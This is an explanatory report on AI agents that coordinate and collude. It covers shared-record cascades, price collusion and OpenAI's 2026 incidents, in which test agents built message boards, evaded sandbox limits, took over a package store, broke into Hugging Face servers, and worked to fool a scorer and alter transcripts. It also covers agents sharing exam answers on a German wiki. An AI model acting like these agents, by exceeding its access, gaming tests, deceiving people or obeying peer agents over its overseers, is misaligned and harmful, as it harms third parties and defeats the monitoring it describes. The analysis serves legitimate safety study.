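# Collusion and coordination among AI agents that learn from one another

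## How one AI agent can change another

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Companies often run many agents at once on related work, and one agent's actions can change what others do later. It may leave a note that another agent reads, or a developer may train the next version on data that includes its behaviour. Agents that influence one another in these ways can divide up work and catch mistakes, but they can also spread mistakes or cooperate against people who rely on them.

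A model consists mainly of weights, the learned numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds to a given text. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so a conversation with one customer does not by itself affect what the next customer gets. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights, each working from its own text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model plus software that keeps it in a loop of planning, acting with a tool and observing the result. It counts every running instance as a separate agent, even when instances share the same weights.

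An update is any lasting change in an agent's behavior, whether it comes through the agent's weights, its saved memory or a record it reads.

### Four routes

One agent can change another most quickly through a shared record, such as a message board, wiki, memory or library of solutions that several agents read and write. When one agent writes an entry and another reads it, the text shapes the second agent's next action without changing its weights. The effect can occur within seconds, and it reaches any agent with access, including agents that run on another company's model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which hostile content in shared files reached 60 to 80 per cent of the agents over up to eight handoffs. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare, though office agents working for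 different employees may come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code.

One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies each have a computer, email and memory, and share a group chat. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked for it to be looked up. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that came across the file took its name as proof that the list existed, and the four searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them that there was no list. The error left a trace because entries in a shared record stay where an agent put them. An investigator can follow these entries if the store records who wrote them and keeps old versions.

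One agent can also influence another through retraining on pooled user data, which changes the model's weights. A developer gathers conversations, ratings or transactions from many customers, trains a new version on them and releases it. A habit that pleased one agent's users can then appear in an agent that serves other people. The change reaches everyone on the new version at once, but the release may come weeks or months after the data was gathered. The developer knows the release date and may still have the data, while customers usually see only that the agent behaves differently. Pricing software that pools data from competing firms is a related commercial example.

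Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. Developers typically run many instances in parallel on practice tasks, score each attempt and adjust the one set of weights that all the instances share. Suppose one instance in a thousand finds a shortcut that fools the scorer. The others never see it, but the adjustment makes every instance slightly more likely to take it. More of them then earn the high score, so the next adjustment strengthens the habit. A rare trick can become standard within a single training run, and it reaches customers if the company releases the resulting weights. Saved transcripts and scores may show when the trick appeared, but the weights are much less informative. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, consider it extraordinarily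 difficult to determine which weights or training episodes produced a collusive outcome.

Finally, developers train models on text that other models wrote. Some do this deliberately, to pass a large model's skills to a smaller one. Others do it unknowingly, when they collect web pages that models wrote. This route is usually slow because it requires a round of training, but it can carry changes from one company's models to another's and then to later generations. It also tends to be the hardest to trace, because unless developers generated the text themselves, they can seldom tell which model wrote it.

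### Coordination and collusion

Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another, whether or not anyone objects. Much of the current vocabulary for its failures comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025), which sorts them by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as between competitors in a market.

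Capable AI agents with no hostile intent can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had both make way for an emergency vehicle. One yielded to the right and the other to the left, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents or their owners against the interest or rules of a third party who is entitled to their independence or loyalty. This definition is tighter than "unwanted cooperation", which doesn't specify who must object. For example, two delivery agents might agree that one will cover the north of a city and the other the south. If both work for the same courier firm, this is coordination but not collusion, and customers get their parcels sooner. If they work for rival firms, the same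 agreement may be a cartel. In 2025 the European Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined 329 million euros for a cartel that included, as Idowu and colleagues recount, a division of geographic markets. Humans made that agreement, but customers would have been just as entitled to competition if two agents had made it.

Two sellers' agents that keep prices high are a harder case. In a hypothetical from Reid and colleagues, each owner tells an agent only to maximise profit margins. After many price changes, the agents learn from their records that rivals match every cut and often follow a rise, so each agent stops undercutting and prices settle well above the competitive level. Buyers pay more as a result, and the agents' conduct breaks the marketplace's rules. This is tacit collusion, which the parties sustain by reacting to each other's conduct, without any message or agreement.

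Now let two agents sit an exam that a developer has set to measure each one's ability, and let them swap answers. Nobody pays too much for anything. Still, the examiner was entitled to independent work and gets a false measurement, so the swap is collusion too. (OpenAI's test agents, which in 2026 communicated over a message board that nobody had intended them to have, raise this problem on a large scale.)

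*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal version of the definition. Let π and π′ be two ways a group of agents might behave, and let Uᵢ measure how well agent i does. Then π′ is collusive relative to π if Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for each of at least two colluders j, while Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for one or more victims i. This nearly fits the sellers, but π has to be competitive pricing, which nobody observes once the agents have stopped competing. The definition is harder to apply to the exam, because the examiner has to count as a player with a U of their own.

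In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) object that language models may have no coherent U, and they let outside parties, such as the platform's operator, define harm. They also count coordination as collusion only if the agents communicate. Observing another agent's past actions counts as communication, so the sellers' agents still qualify. The communication must in principle also cause the harmful act, but Rose and colleagues accept a correlation because a causal test would require rerunning events without the messages.

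The condition does exclude one kind of cooperation that hardly arises among humans. An agent that faces a near-copy of itself might work out that the copy will choose as it does, and cooperate for that reason alone. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning through decades of decision theory. Two sellers who rent the same model could therefore start with high prices before either agent has seen the other's. Buyers would lose just as much as if the agents had colluded through messages or reactions, but a search for either would find nothing. The obvious remedy would be to make the sellers use different models.

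### Does collusion require intent?

Some definitions of collusion imply intent by requiring secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the designer's rules, and agents can hardly keep a secret without something like a purpose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also requires secrecy but says AI systems may collude without explicit malicious intent, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Secrecy is a poor test in any case, because the sellers' agents post their prices publicly.

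The best argument for requiring intent is that, without it, competent selling would count as collusion. Any competent seller in a small market notices that rivals match price cuts, and takes this into account when setting prices. Collusion also carries penalties. Idowu and colleagues point out that it is nearly impossible to prove whether an agent meant to coordinate or stumbled into a profitable state, so penalties may fall unfairly on firms that never programmed the behaviour.

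Foxabbott and colleagues dropped intent from their definition of collusion because buyers lose the same amount whether or not it was intended. A test that depends on intent would rarely detect collusion, since nobody can verify a state of mind, and it would give firms a reason to hand their pricing to software. Reid and colleagues likewise use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming that the agents understand or intend it.

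The second argument is stronger for anyone trying to detect or prevent the harm, so the definition above leaves out intent. The first still holds when deciding on punishment. An agent's own text does not settle whether it intended to collude. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that in a test by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". That would be close to a confession from a human manager, but it is weaker evidence from a language model, because the reasoning a model writes out does not always match what drives its actions.

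### Cascades and common causes

The invented contact list was not collusion, because no agent gained from it. Hammond and colleagues class such failures as effects of how agents connect, separate from their three categories. These effects can take two quite different forms.

In a cascade, an error or behaviour spreads from agent to agent, and each agent that picks it up can pass it on. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's error becomes another's trusted input. How far it spreads depends heavily on how the agents are connected. In the 29,000 runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, experimenters put faults into the messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53 per cent of their tasks, compared with about 3 per cent for chains and hierarchies, because the correct evidence could travel by another path. Of the failures,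 21 per cent gave no immediate signal. A single pool that every agent reads offers no second path, and the clinical review reports that such pools are the most vulnerable arrangement.

The first mistake may matter less than how the group handles it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs and traced them mainly to failures of repair, verification and agreement. The AI Village case fits that finding, since the group went four days without correcting what o3 had invented.

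A common cause is a single source, such as a bad update, that makes many agents fail together without any of them influencing another. Shared weights are the clearest example, but even separately built models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If both had guessed at random on a four-option question, that figure would be only a third. Identical mistakes are therefore not enough to show that one agent copied another.

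Timing and contact help distinguish a cascade from a common cause. A cascade spreads from one agent to the next along their connections, so it doesn't reach agents with no contact. A common cause can affect agents that have never communicated, often on the day of a release. Cutting the connections stops a cascade, though the infected notes and memories still need cleaning. It does nothing about a bad update, which the developer has to withdraw. The two problems can also occur together, because agents with the same blind spots are worse at catching one another's errors. Using a variety of agents doesn't guarantee protection, since the four agents that hunted for the list came from more than one company.

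### Three questions about responsibility

After a harm, people tend to ask "who did it?", which can mean what caused it, who deserves blame for it, or who must pay.

Attribution means identifying which agent, update or party caused an outcome. It can fail because the record is incomplete, or because the step that mattered is hard to pick out even in a complete record. Reid and colleagues also describe cases with no such step, in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm. Once the agent is found, identifying a person requires linking the agent to whoever authorised it, and this link breaks if several people's agents act through one account.

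Blame depends on what somebody knew, or should have known, and chose to do. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on a party that intended no harm. Hammond and colleagues therefore list moral responsibility and legal liability separately among the unresolved questions about harms that no single AI system caused.

For the two sellers, the questions of cause, blame and repayment have different answers. The two agents together caused the high price, since neither could have kept it up alone. An owner who asked for a good margin and had no warning deserves little blame, while one who read the agent's logs and left it running deserves much more. A legislature could still make both owners repay the buyers, because both kept the money.

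## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on its own exercise. But about 1,200 of them traded messages on a board that agents had improvised, and about 700 took part in the attack. All of this happened during OpenAI's training and tests, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

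Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the events back to the spring. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They drew on a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote along the way.

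### From one note to a message board

The first board formed during training. In May and June OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning, and many of the practice tasks gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. They could still install software from a package store, an internal server that supplies common programs. On May 12 one agent needed a protein database file but could not reach it, so it left a note in the store for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

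Other agents came across similar notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given them all access to the store so they could install software, so they didn't have to break into anything. The notes soon contained more than requests, and by May 26 some agents had reached the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions, partly by using information from the board. On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity test took administrator control of the store itself.

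Some OpenAI staff saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* (2026), a critical commentary, concludes that employees saw the board more than once and decided neither to halt work nor to tell their superiors. The June advice supports the claim that they decided not to halt work. As for telling superiors, OpenAI writes only that the board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders in charge of the July response, which leaves open whether anyone decided against telling them.

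Late on July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline. Responders discovered the takeover, revoked the agents' credentials and had a new store running by July 6. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

### The second board and the intrusion

The main test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days.

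The agents had a new board within a day. OpenAI dates the board's first message to 16:01 UTC on July 8. Most agents eventually used a second board, which started that night when an agent concluded that its exercise had no solution and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

According to *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours the group had a cheat that would work on any of the exercises. The agents did not trust it, because some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to get past this check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the cheat would have earned full marks.

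This mistake spread much as the invented contact list did in the AI Village: newcomers picked it up from the board and acted on it. The agents were sometimes quicker to correct one another. When one agent predicted the timing of the next wave of computer resets from very little data, others soon reported that the prediction was wrong. They could watch the resets happen, whereas the scorer ran only after an agent had finished.

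The agents targeted Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there that would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10 one agent obtained working credentials for several Hugging Face accounts and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it extracted data from one of the company's servers. A second agent confirmed the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. By July 13 the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

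At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, after an alert about a separate attack by agents on its research systems, and official inquiries followed.

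### How the agents divided the work

The board's users sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the 1,200 users joined the attack, and most of the others were not using the board when the attack was at its height. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined.

About ten hours after the main board started, an agent arrived with the same exercise as the board's founder and a much larger budget. Coordination began when the founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer then started assigning work to other agents, and while it was active it sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from nearly 20 per cent on the first day to about 5 per cent by the time of the attack. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them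 on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

It still did not run the group. Other coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face, and the board had rules that any agent could invoke. An agent could post "HOLD" to stop others from touching something, or "VETO" to block a proposal. These rules worked unevenly. One team waited through an announced countdown before replacing a colleague's missing file. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

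Agents also reinvented things other agents had already made. On July 9 one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set one up, apparently without having seen the first. Several hours after that, an agent inspected another's mailbox and deliberately copied the idea, the first such case in the investigators' records. Without the agents' written reasoning, all these mailboxes would have looked like a single idea spreading from agent to agent.

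Some joint experiments could yield information about the scorer but crash the agent that ran them or leave its exercise beyond repair. Coordinators therefore appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. One agent that had agreed to take part tried to delay for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent's chances were already poor and the result would help hundreds. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it went ahead.

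The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its attempt near the end of its own run, after calculating that the risk to its exercise outweighed the likely benefit. In an earlier case, an agent tried to force a reset of its own computer after another agent urged it to, and never reported back. The other agents warned everyone against repeating the test.

This cooperation resembles the earlier example of agents swapping exam answers, but it fits the definition of collusion less well than it first appears to, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account of the case, reports that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores. Foxabbott and colleagues' formula tests whether at least two colluders ended up better off, so it might miss one of the largest known cases of agents cooperating against their tester. A workable definition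 has to count the benefit agents were pursuing, even if they never obtained it.

### Notes and weights

The agents changed one another by two of the routes described earlier, a shared record and reinforcement learning.

On the morning of July 11, the share of established board users taking part in the attack rose within hours from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent, after news of one agent's success reached the others. Agents could also use notes left by agents running on other models. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to customers but that ran here with reduced safeguards. One Sol agent read protected data with a credential it had found on the board. On July 19, agents running on a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's later Astra, found material that earlier agents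 had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control.

Reinforcement learning worked more slowly. OpenAI reconstructed the process from the agents' reasoning in past training runs. An agent would leave a file in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself. Another would find the file, infer that other agents were present and use the same place to ask for help. OpenAI calls such cases rare but believes that training reinforced them and that, by July, this had probably made a message board a more obvious idea to the agents.

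The clean-up of July 6 offers a rough test of this account, because it erased the notes but left the weights unchanged. The agents that built the second board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. They posted their first message about 19 hours after the earliest July runs in the investigators' records began. They could not have learned the habit from the old notes, so they must have either acquired it in training or developed it again independently.

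The second possibility is hard to dismiss. The agents in May had no earlier board to imitate when they started theirs, and on July 8 the founder of the main board did not know that others had already set up a smaller one. Any capable model that is stuck on a task and can write to a place that others read might come up with the idea. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have to compare the model with one that had the same training but no board, and it reports no such comparison. The METR and Redwood investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence for this route comes from OpenAI alone.

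One of OpenAI's measurements does support it. In a training run that contributed to the main research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, while serious forms of it, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This pattern would be expected if training rewarded useful exchanges but not idle notes, although OpenAI gives no figures for how much reward the exchanges earned. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have shown nothing unusual as the problem grew.

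### Why the agents joined

The best-supported explanation starts with the exercises. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises cannot be completed in the intended way, though an unsolved exercise is not necessarily impossible.

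An impossible exercise gave an agent a reason to look for help, but it doesn't explain why the agent kept going instead of reporting that it was stuck. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and found that its agents rarely gave up. They were more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning effort. Long, fruitless work may push agents towards riskier methods, or agents with more time may have had more chances to come across the board. OpenAI's figures do not separate these two explanations.

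Training to work with other agents may explain how the agents behaved once they found the board. OpenAI teaches its models to delegate tasks and exchange information through an official tool, and it thinks they carried this habit into settings where they didn't have the tool. The habit matters because agents on the board often treated a stranger's message as an instruction. In one case, an agent recognised in its reasoning that the user had asked for an attack on the test program, not on Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

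Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks this training played a large role. A model trained as a subagent, which takes its tasks from a coordinating agent, may defer to any agent that sounds like a coordinator. Anderson also cites instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The explanation would be stronger if Anthropic trains its models in a similar way. Otherwise, the tendency may come from something more general, which would be harder to remove.

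One agent that recognised the attack as out of scope cited other agents as a reason to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson argues that such reasoning shows a group of agents can behave worse than its members would alone, so testing them one at a time is not enough. But Anderson adds that the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have given them a justification for something they were inclined to do anyway. The board's 1,200 users were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, which is consistent with this possibility.

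Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify their reasons for joining. Most gave several. Of the 100, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited finding solutions or records of past attempts, 25 cited direct assignments, and only 21 cited helping peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that most agents joined because the attack looked useful for their own exercises. The rush on July 11 is also consistent with this, since it followed a breakthrough that made the attack more useful to everyone.

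But the board had also influenced what looked useful to the agents, by spreading the belief that the scorer checked their methods and by making information about the scorer worth having. Other agents' example probably weakened restraint more than it created a motive. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A few declined to take part or limited what they did, but ethical concerns rarely changed agents' behaviour otherwise. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

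Some agents brought their doubts to the board instead. One asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another refused because this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The first agent obeyed. Both were using a computer that agents had already broken into, so the agents could enforce a limit through the board while the larger violation continued.

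These explanations apply to different stages. Impossible exercises and persistence led agents to start searching, training in collaboration made them responsive to what they found, and the board gave them a common project. Better exercises would remove much of the initial pressure to search, but OpenAI concedes that it can hardly ensure every problem is solvable as intended at the scale of its training. It may be more practical to reduce the agents' tendency to take directions from unknown agents.

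The attack was a cascade that spread from one agent to another, but it also had a common cause, because nearly all the agents shared the same weights. Anderson warns that under these conditions, if one instance goes wrong in a particular situation, many others are likely to follow. A copy of the same model would therefore make a poor monitor.

### What the investigators could not settle

The METR and Redwood team had far better access than outsiders usually get. They could match almost any message to the agent that wrote it, whereas the people who investigated agents' messages on a German wiki had to trace them from outside. The team took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. However, OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the team on a list of seven questions. This scope excluded the first board's origins in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and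 the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

They could not run the main research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. This ruled out the most informative experiment, giving the same model the same exercises with and without a board.

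At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained records that agents had altered in places. All the alterations that the investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer rather than human readers, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to detect. The agents under investigation could therefore change some of the evidence, which seriously complicates any attempt to trace a failure to one agent.

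There was also far too much text for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively towards Hugging Face. When the investigators had another agent review the episode, it suggested that the first summary had made the behaviour sound too alarming, partly because the board had approved what the agent did.

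It is unclear how much the agents gained by working together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have, especially where an experiment required one agent to sacrifice its own run. But the group never achieved its main aim of fooling the scorer in general, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Anderson cites research by Anthropic in which coordinated groups found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Coordination may help more in a real attack, because defenders have less time to respond when many agents act at once.

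### Would production safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the protections that surround its products. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its assignment during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and standing instructions from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut that rate to less than 1 per cent of its original level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

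These results suggest that customers were at much less risk than the incident alone implies. They provide less evidence about groups of agents. Even a hundredfold reduction could leave a few willing agents among tens of thousands, and about 1,200 agents later used a board that began with a single request for help. A test that measures agents individually would not show what happens after such a request. The protections were also missing where the incident happened, so the new monitoring is meant to cover training and testing as well.

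The figures are OpenAI's own. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in OpenAI's products would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their remit. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thezvi reports the agreements but objects that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, is to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. The METR and Redwood team could not investigate how training contributed to the agents' behaviour in July.

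## Agents' messages on a German wiki, traced from outside

On September 4, 2026, Von Arx, Byrd and two colleagues reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that another large group of agents had been exchanging messages, this time on the public internet. They counted about 18,000 posts, which the agents had made over roughly six weeks under more than 3,700 names. About 17,000 of the posts were on DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers believe the agents were doing training or testing exercises inside OpenAI and were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

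The people who investigated that attack had transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but Von Arx and her co-authors could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki and which network addresses visited it.

### Why the agents shared answers

Each exercise was a series of timed questions, usually five, about facts an agent could look up online. In one example, the agent believed it had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then a break of 43 minutes and 30 seconds, and then 65 seconds for the next question. It could search the web during the break, but it didn't know what the next question would be. After a first question about tobacco use in the United States in 1990, for instance, it had to guess which part of the question would change. An agent that learned the next question at the start of the break would have about 40 times as long to find the answer.

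Many agents received questions that others had already answered, which made one agent's answers useful to the rest. An agent could prepare during the break or copy an earlier answer. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) describes records of agents posting answers that others later used for the same questions.

OpenAI had apparently meant the agents only to read the internet, not write to it, but they found ways around that restriction. They first tried to edit a public wiki on May 11, a day before another agent left the first note in OpenAI's package store. On May 24 they began posting lists of useful links on DSEWiki, and on June 16 they started messaging one another directly. They made about 13,000 edits over the next week, roughly three quarters of all their edits on that wiki.

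The wiki's administrator thought the pages were spam. Over five days the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. The agents also made backup copies. Nine times they replaced the front page with their own links, and each time the administrator restored it.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the case proves agents can behave this way on a harmless task. That weakens one explanation of the Hugging Face attack, that the agents broke in because OpenAI had given them hacking exercises. On the wiki, time pressure and repeated questions seem to have been enough to get the agents to start cooperating.

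### Was it collusion?

Von Arx and colleagues say the agents colluded, meaning that they cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers did not intend. Under the definition adopted earlier, collusion depends instead on whether agents or their owners gained at the expense of someone entitled to their independence or loyalty.

The wiki case fits both, for the same reason as the earlier example of agents swapping exam answers. If the exercises were part of training, the next version could also have learned from the copying to look for other agents' notes.

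The definitions give different results when a developer wants its agents to collude. If two sellers deliberately build pricing agents that keep prices high, the agents do what their developers intended, so the researchers' wording would exclude them even though buyers pay too much. That wording covers the wiki case only because the developer was also the party being cheated.

Outside researchers could not fully check whether this case meets either definition, because they could not see the agents' scores. A gain is more plausible here than in the Hugging Face case, since the wiki held answers to questions that agents really faced. Only OpenAI could say how large any gain was.

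### Whose agents were they?

Attribution can identify a company, the model the agents ran on, or the single instance that wrote a message. Even at the company level, "OpenAI's agents" is ambiguous. OpenAI might have been running the agents itself, or a customer might have rented its models and run the agents without OpenAI knowing what they were doing.

The names the agents used were the most obvious clue to their origin. About half, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", seemed to refer to OpenAI, which suggests that the agents had been told they belonged to OpenAI or had picked up the idea in training. But anyone can type any name into a wiki, and a customer's agent might identify itself by the name of the company that made its model. A model from another developer could also have learned the name from text that OpenAI's models wrote.

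About 98.5 per cent of the agents' edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. This is what one would expect if the agents were running inside OpenAI, which, according to the study, depends on Azure more than any other leading AI developer does. It is weak evidence by itself because Microsoft rents Azure to many other organisations.

Within minutes of an edit, the page usually received a read request from an address that OpenAI lists as belonging to its web-browsing tool. The site received 380,901 requests from such addresses in June. An impostor could copy a name but could not easily produce this pattern of requests without using OpenAI's systems. However, OpenAI's models use the same tool when they browse for customers.

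A customer running OpenAI's models on Azure could have left all three clues. The effect of each clue on the two explanations can be written as:

odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue | OpenAI ran the agents) ÷ P(clue | a customer ran them)

If both explanations predict a clue equally well, the clue doesn't change the odds between them. The names, cloud addresses and page requests make it much more likely that OpenAI's models were involved, but they are weak evidence of who was running them.

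The scale of the activity is more informative, because running so many agents for six weeks would have been an unusual expense for a customer. The researchers also could not find the exercises in any public test, and they argue that the safeguards on OpenAI's products would probably have blocked at least one of the things the agents tried. However, a wealthy customer could still have been running a private test, and safeguards sometimes fail.

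Timing is the best evidence that OpenAI controlled the agents. On June 21, visitors began reading the wiki from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI, and they browsed as people do. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on June 22. OpenAI's staff may have discovered the activity and shut it down. OpenAI could also have cut off a customer, or the exercises could have ended that day by coincidence. A few more edits followed on July 1 and 2, so any shutdown was incomplete or did not cover every group of agents.

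Visits from OpenAI peaked on June 26, after the main activity had ended. The researchers counted 33 addresses that day, accounting for 30 per cent of the page views they attribute to OpenAI's staff. This looks like people investigating an incident, though a customer's misuse might also have prompted an investigation. The count is less certain than one based only on registered addresses, because the researchers assigned 42 further addresses to staff partly from similar browsing patterns. In the first version of the study, they called the visiting addresses "OpenAI-related", but in a later version they said the addresses belonged to employees.

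Scale and timing together made OpenAI's own training or testing the most likely explanation. OpenAI largely confirmed this on September 5 in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces. The statement refers to the incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". It treats the case as a failure of OpenAI's models to behave as intended and does not mention a customer.

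### From the company to a model or an instance

The public evidence does not identify the model involved. Several OpenAI models can use the browsing tool, the agents' names refer to the company, and OpenAI's statement did not name a model. By contrast, OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face case mainly to one internal research model. The purpose of the exercises is also uncertain from outside. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) called them a likely test of hacking ability, but the questions concerned ordinary statistics.

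Identifying a single instance is harder still. The 3,700 names are not a count of agents, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. Many names contained dates, but OpenAI had apparently told each agent a random date, so "Mar26" in a name does not show when that agent ran. Wallstreet-online's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* reports that some agents posted under a name almost identical to an administrator's.

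The wiki's edit history still shows the order of events. On June 20, for example, one post described a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another post claimed it had worked. This looks like a technique spreading between agents, but the same instance could have written both posts. The history also has gaps, because DSEWiki does not save edits of 64 characters or fewer. OpenAI could presumably use its internal logs to match each post to the instance that wrote it.

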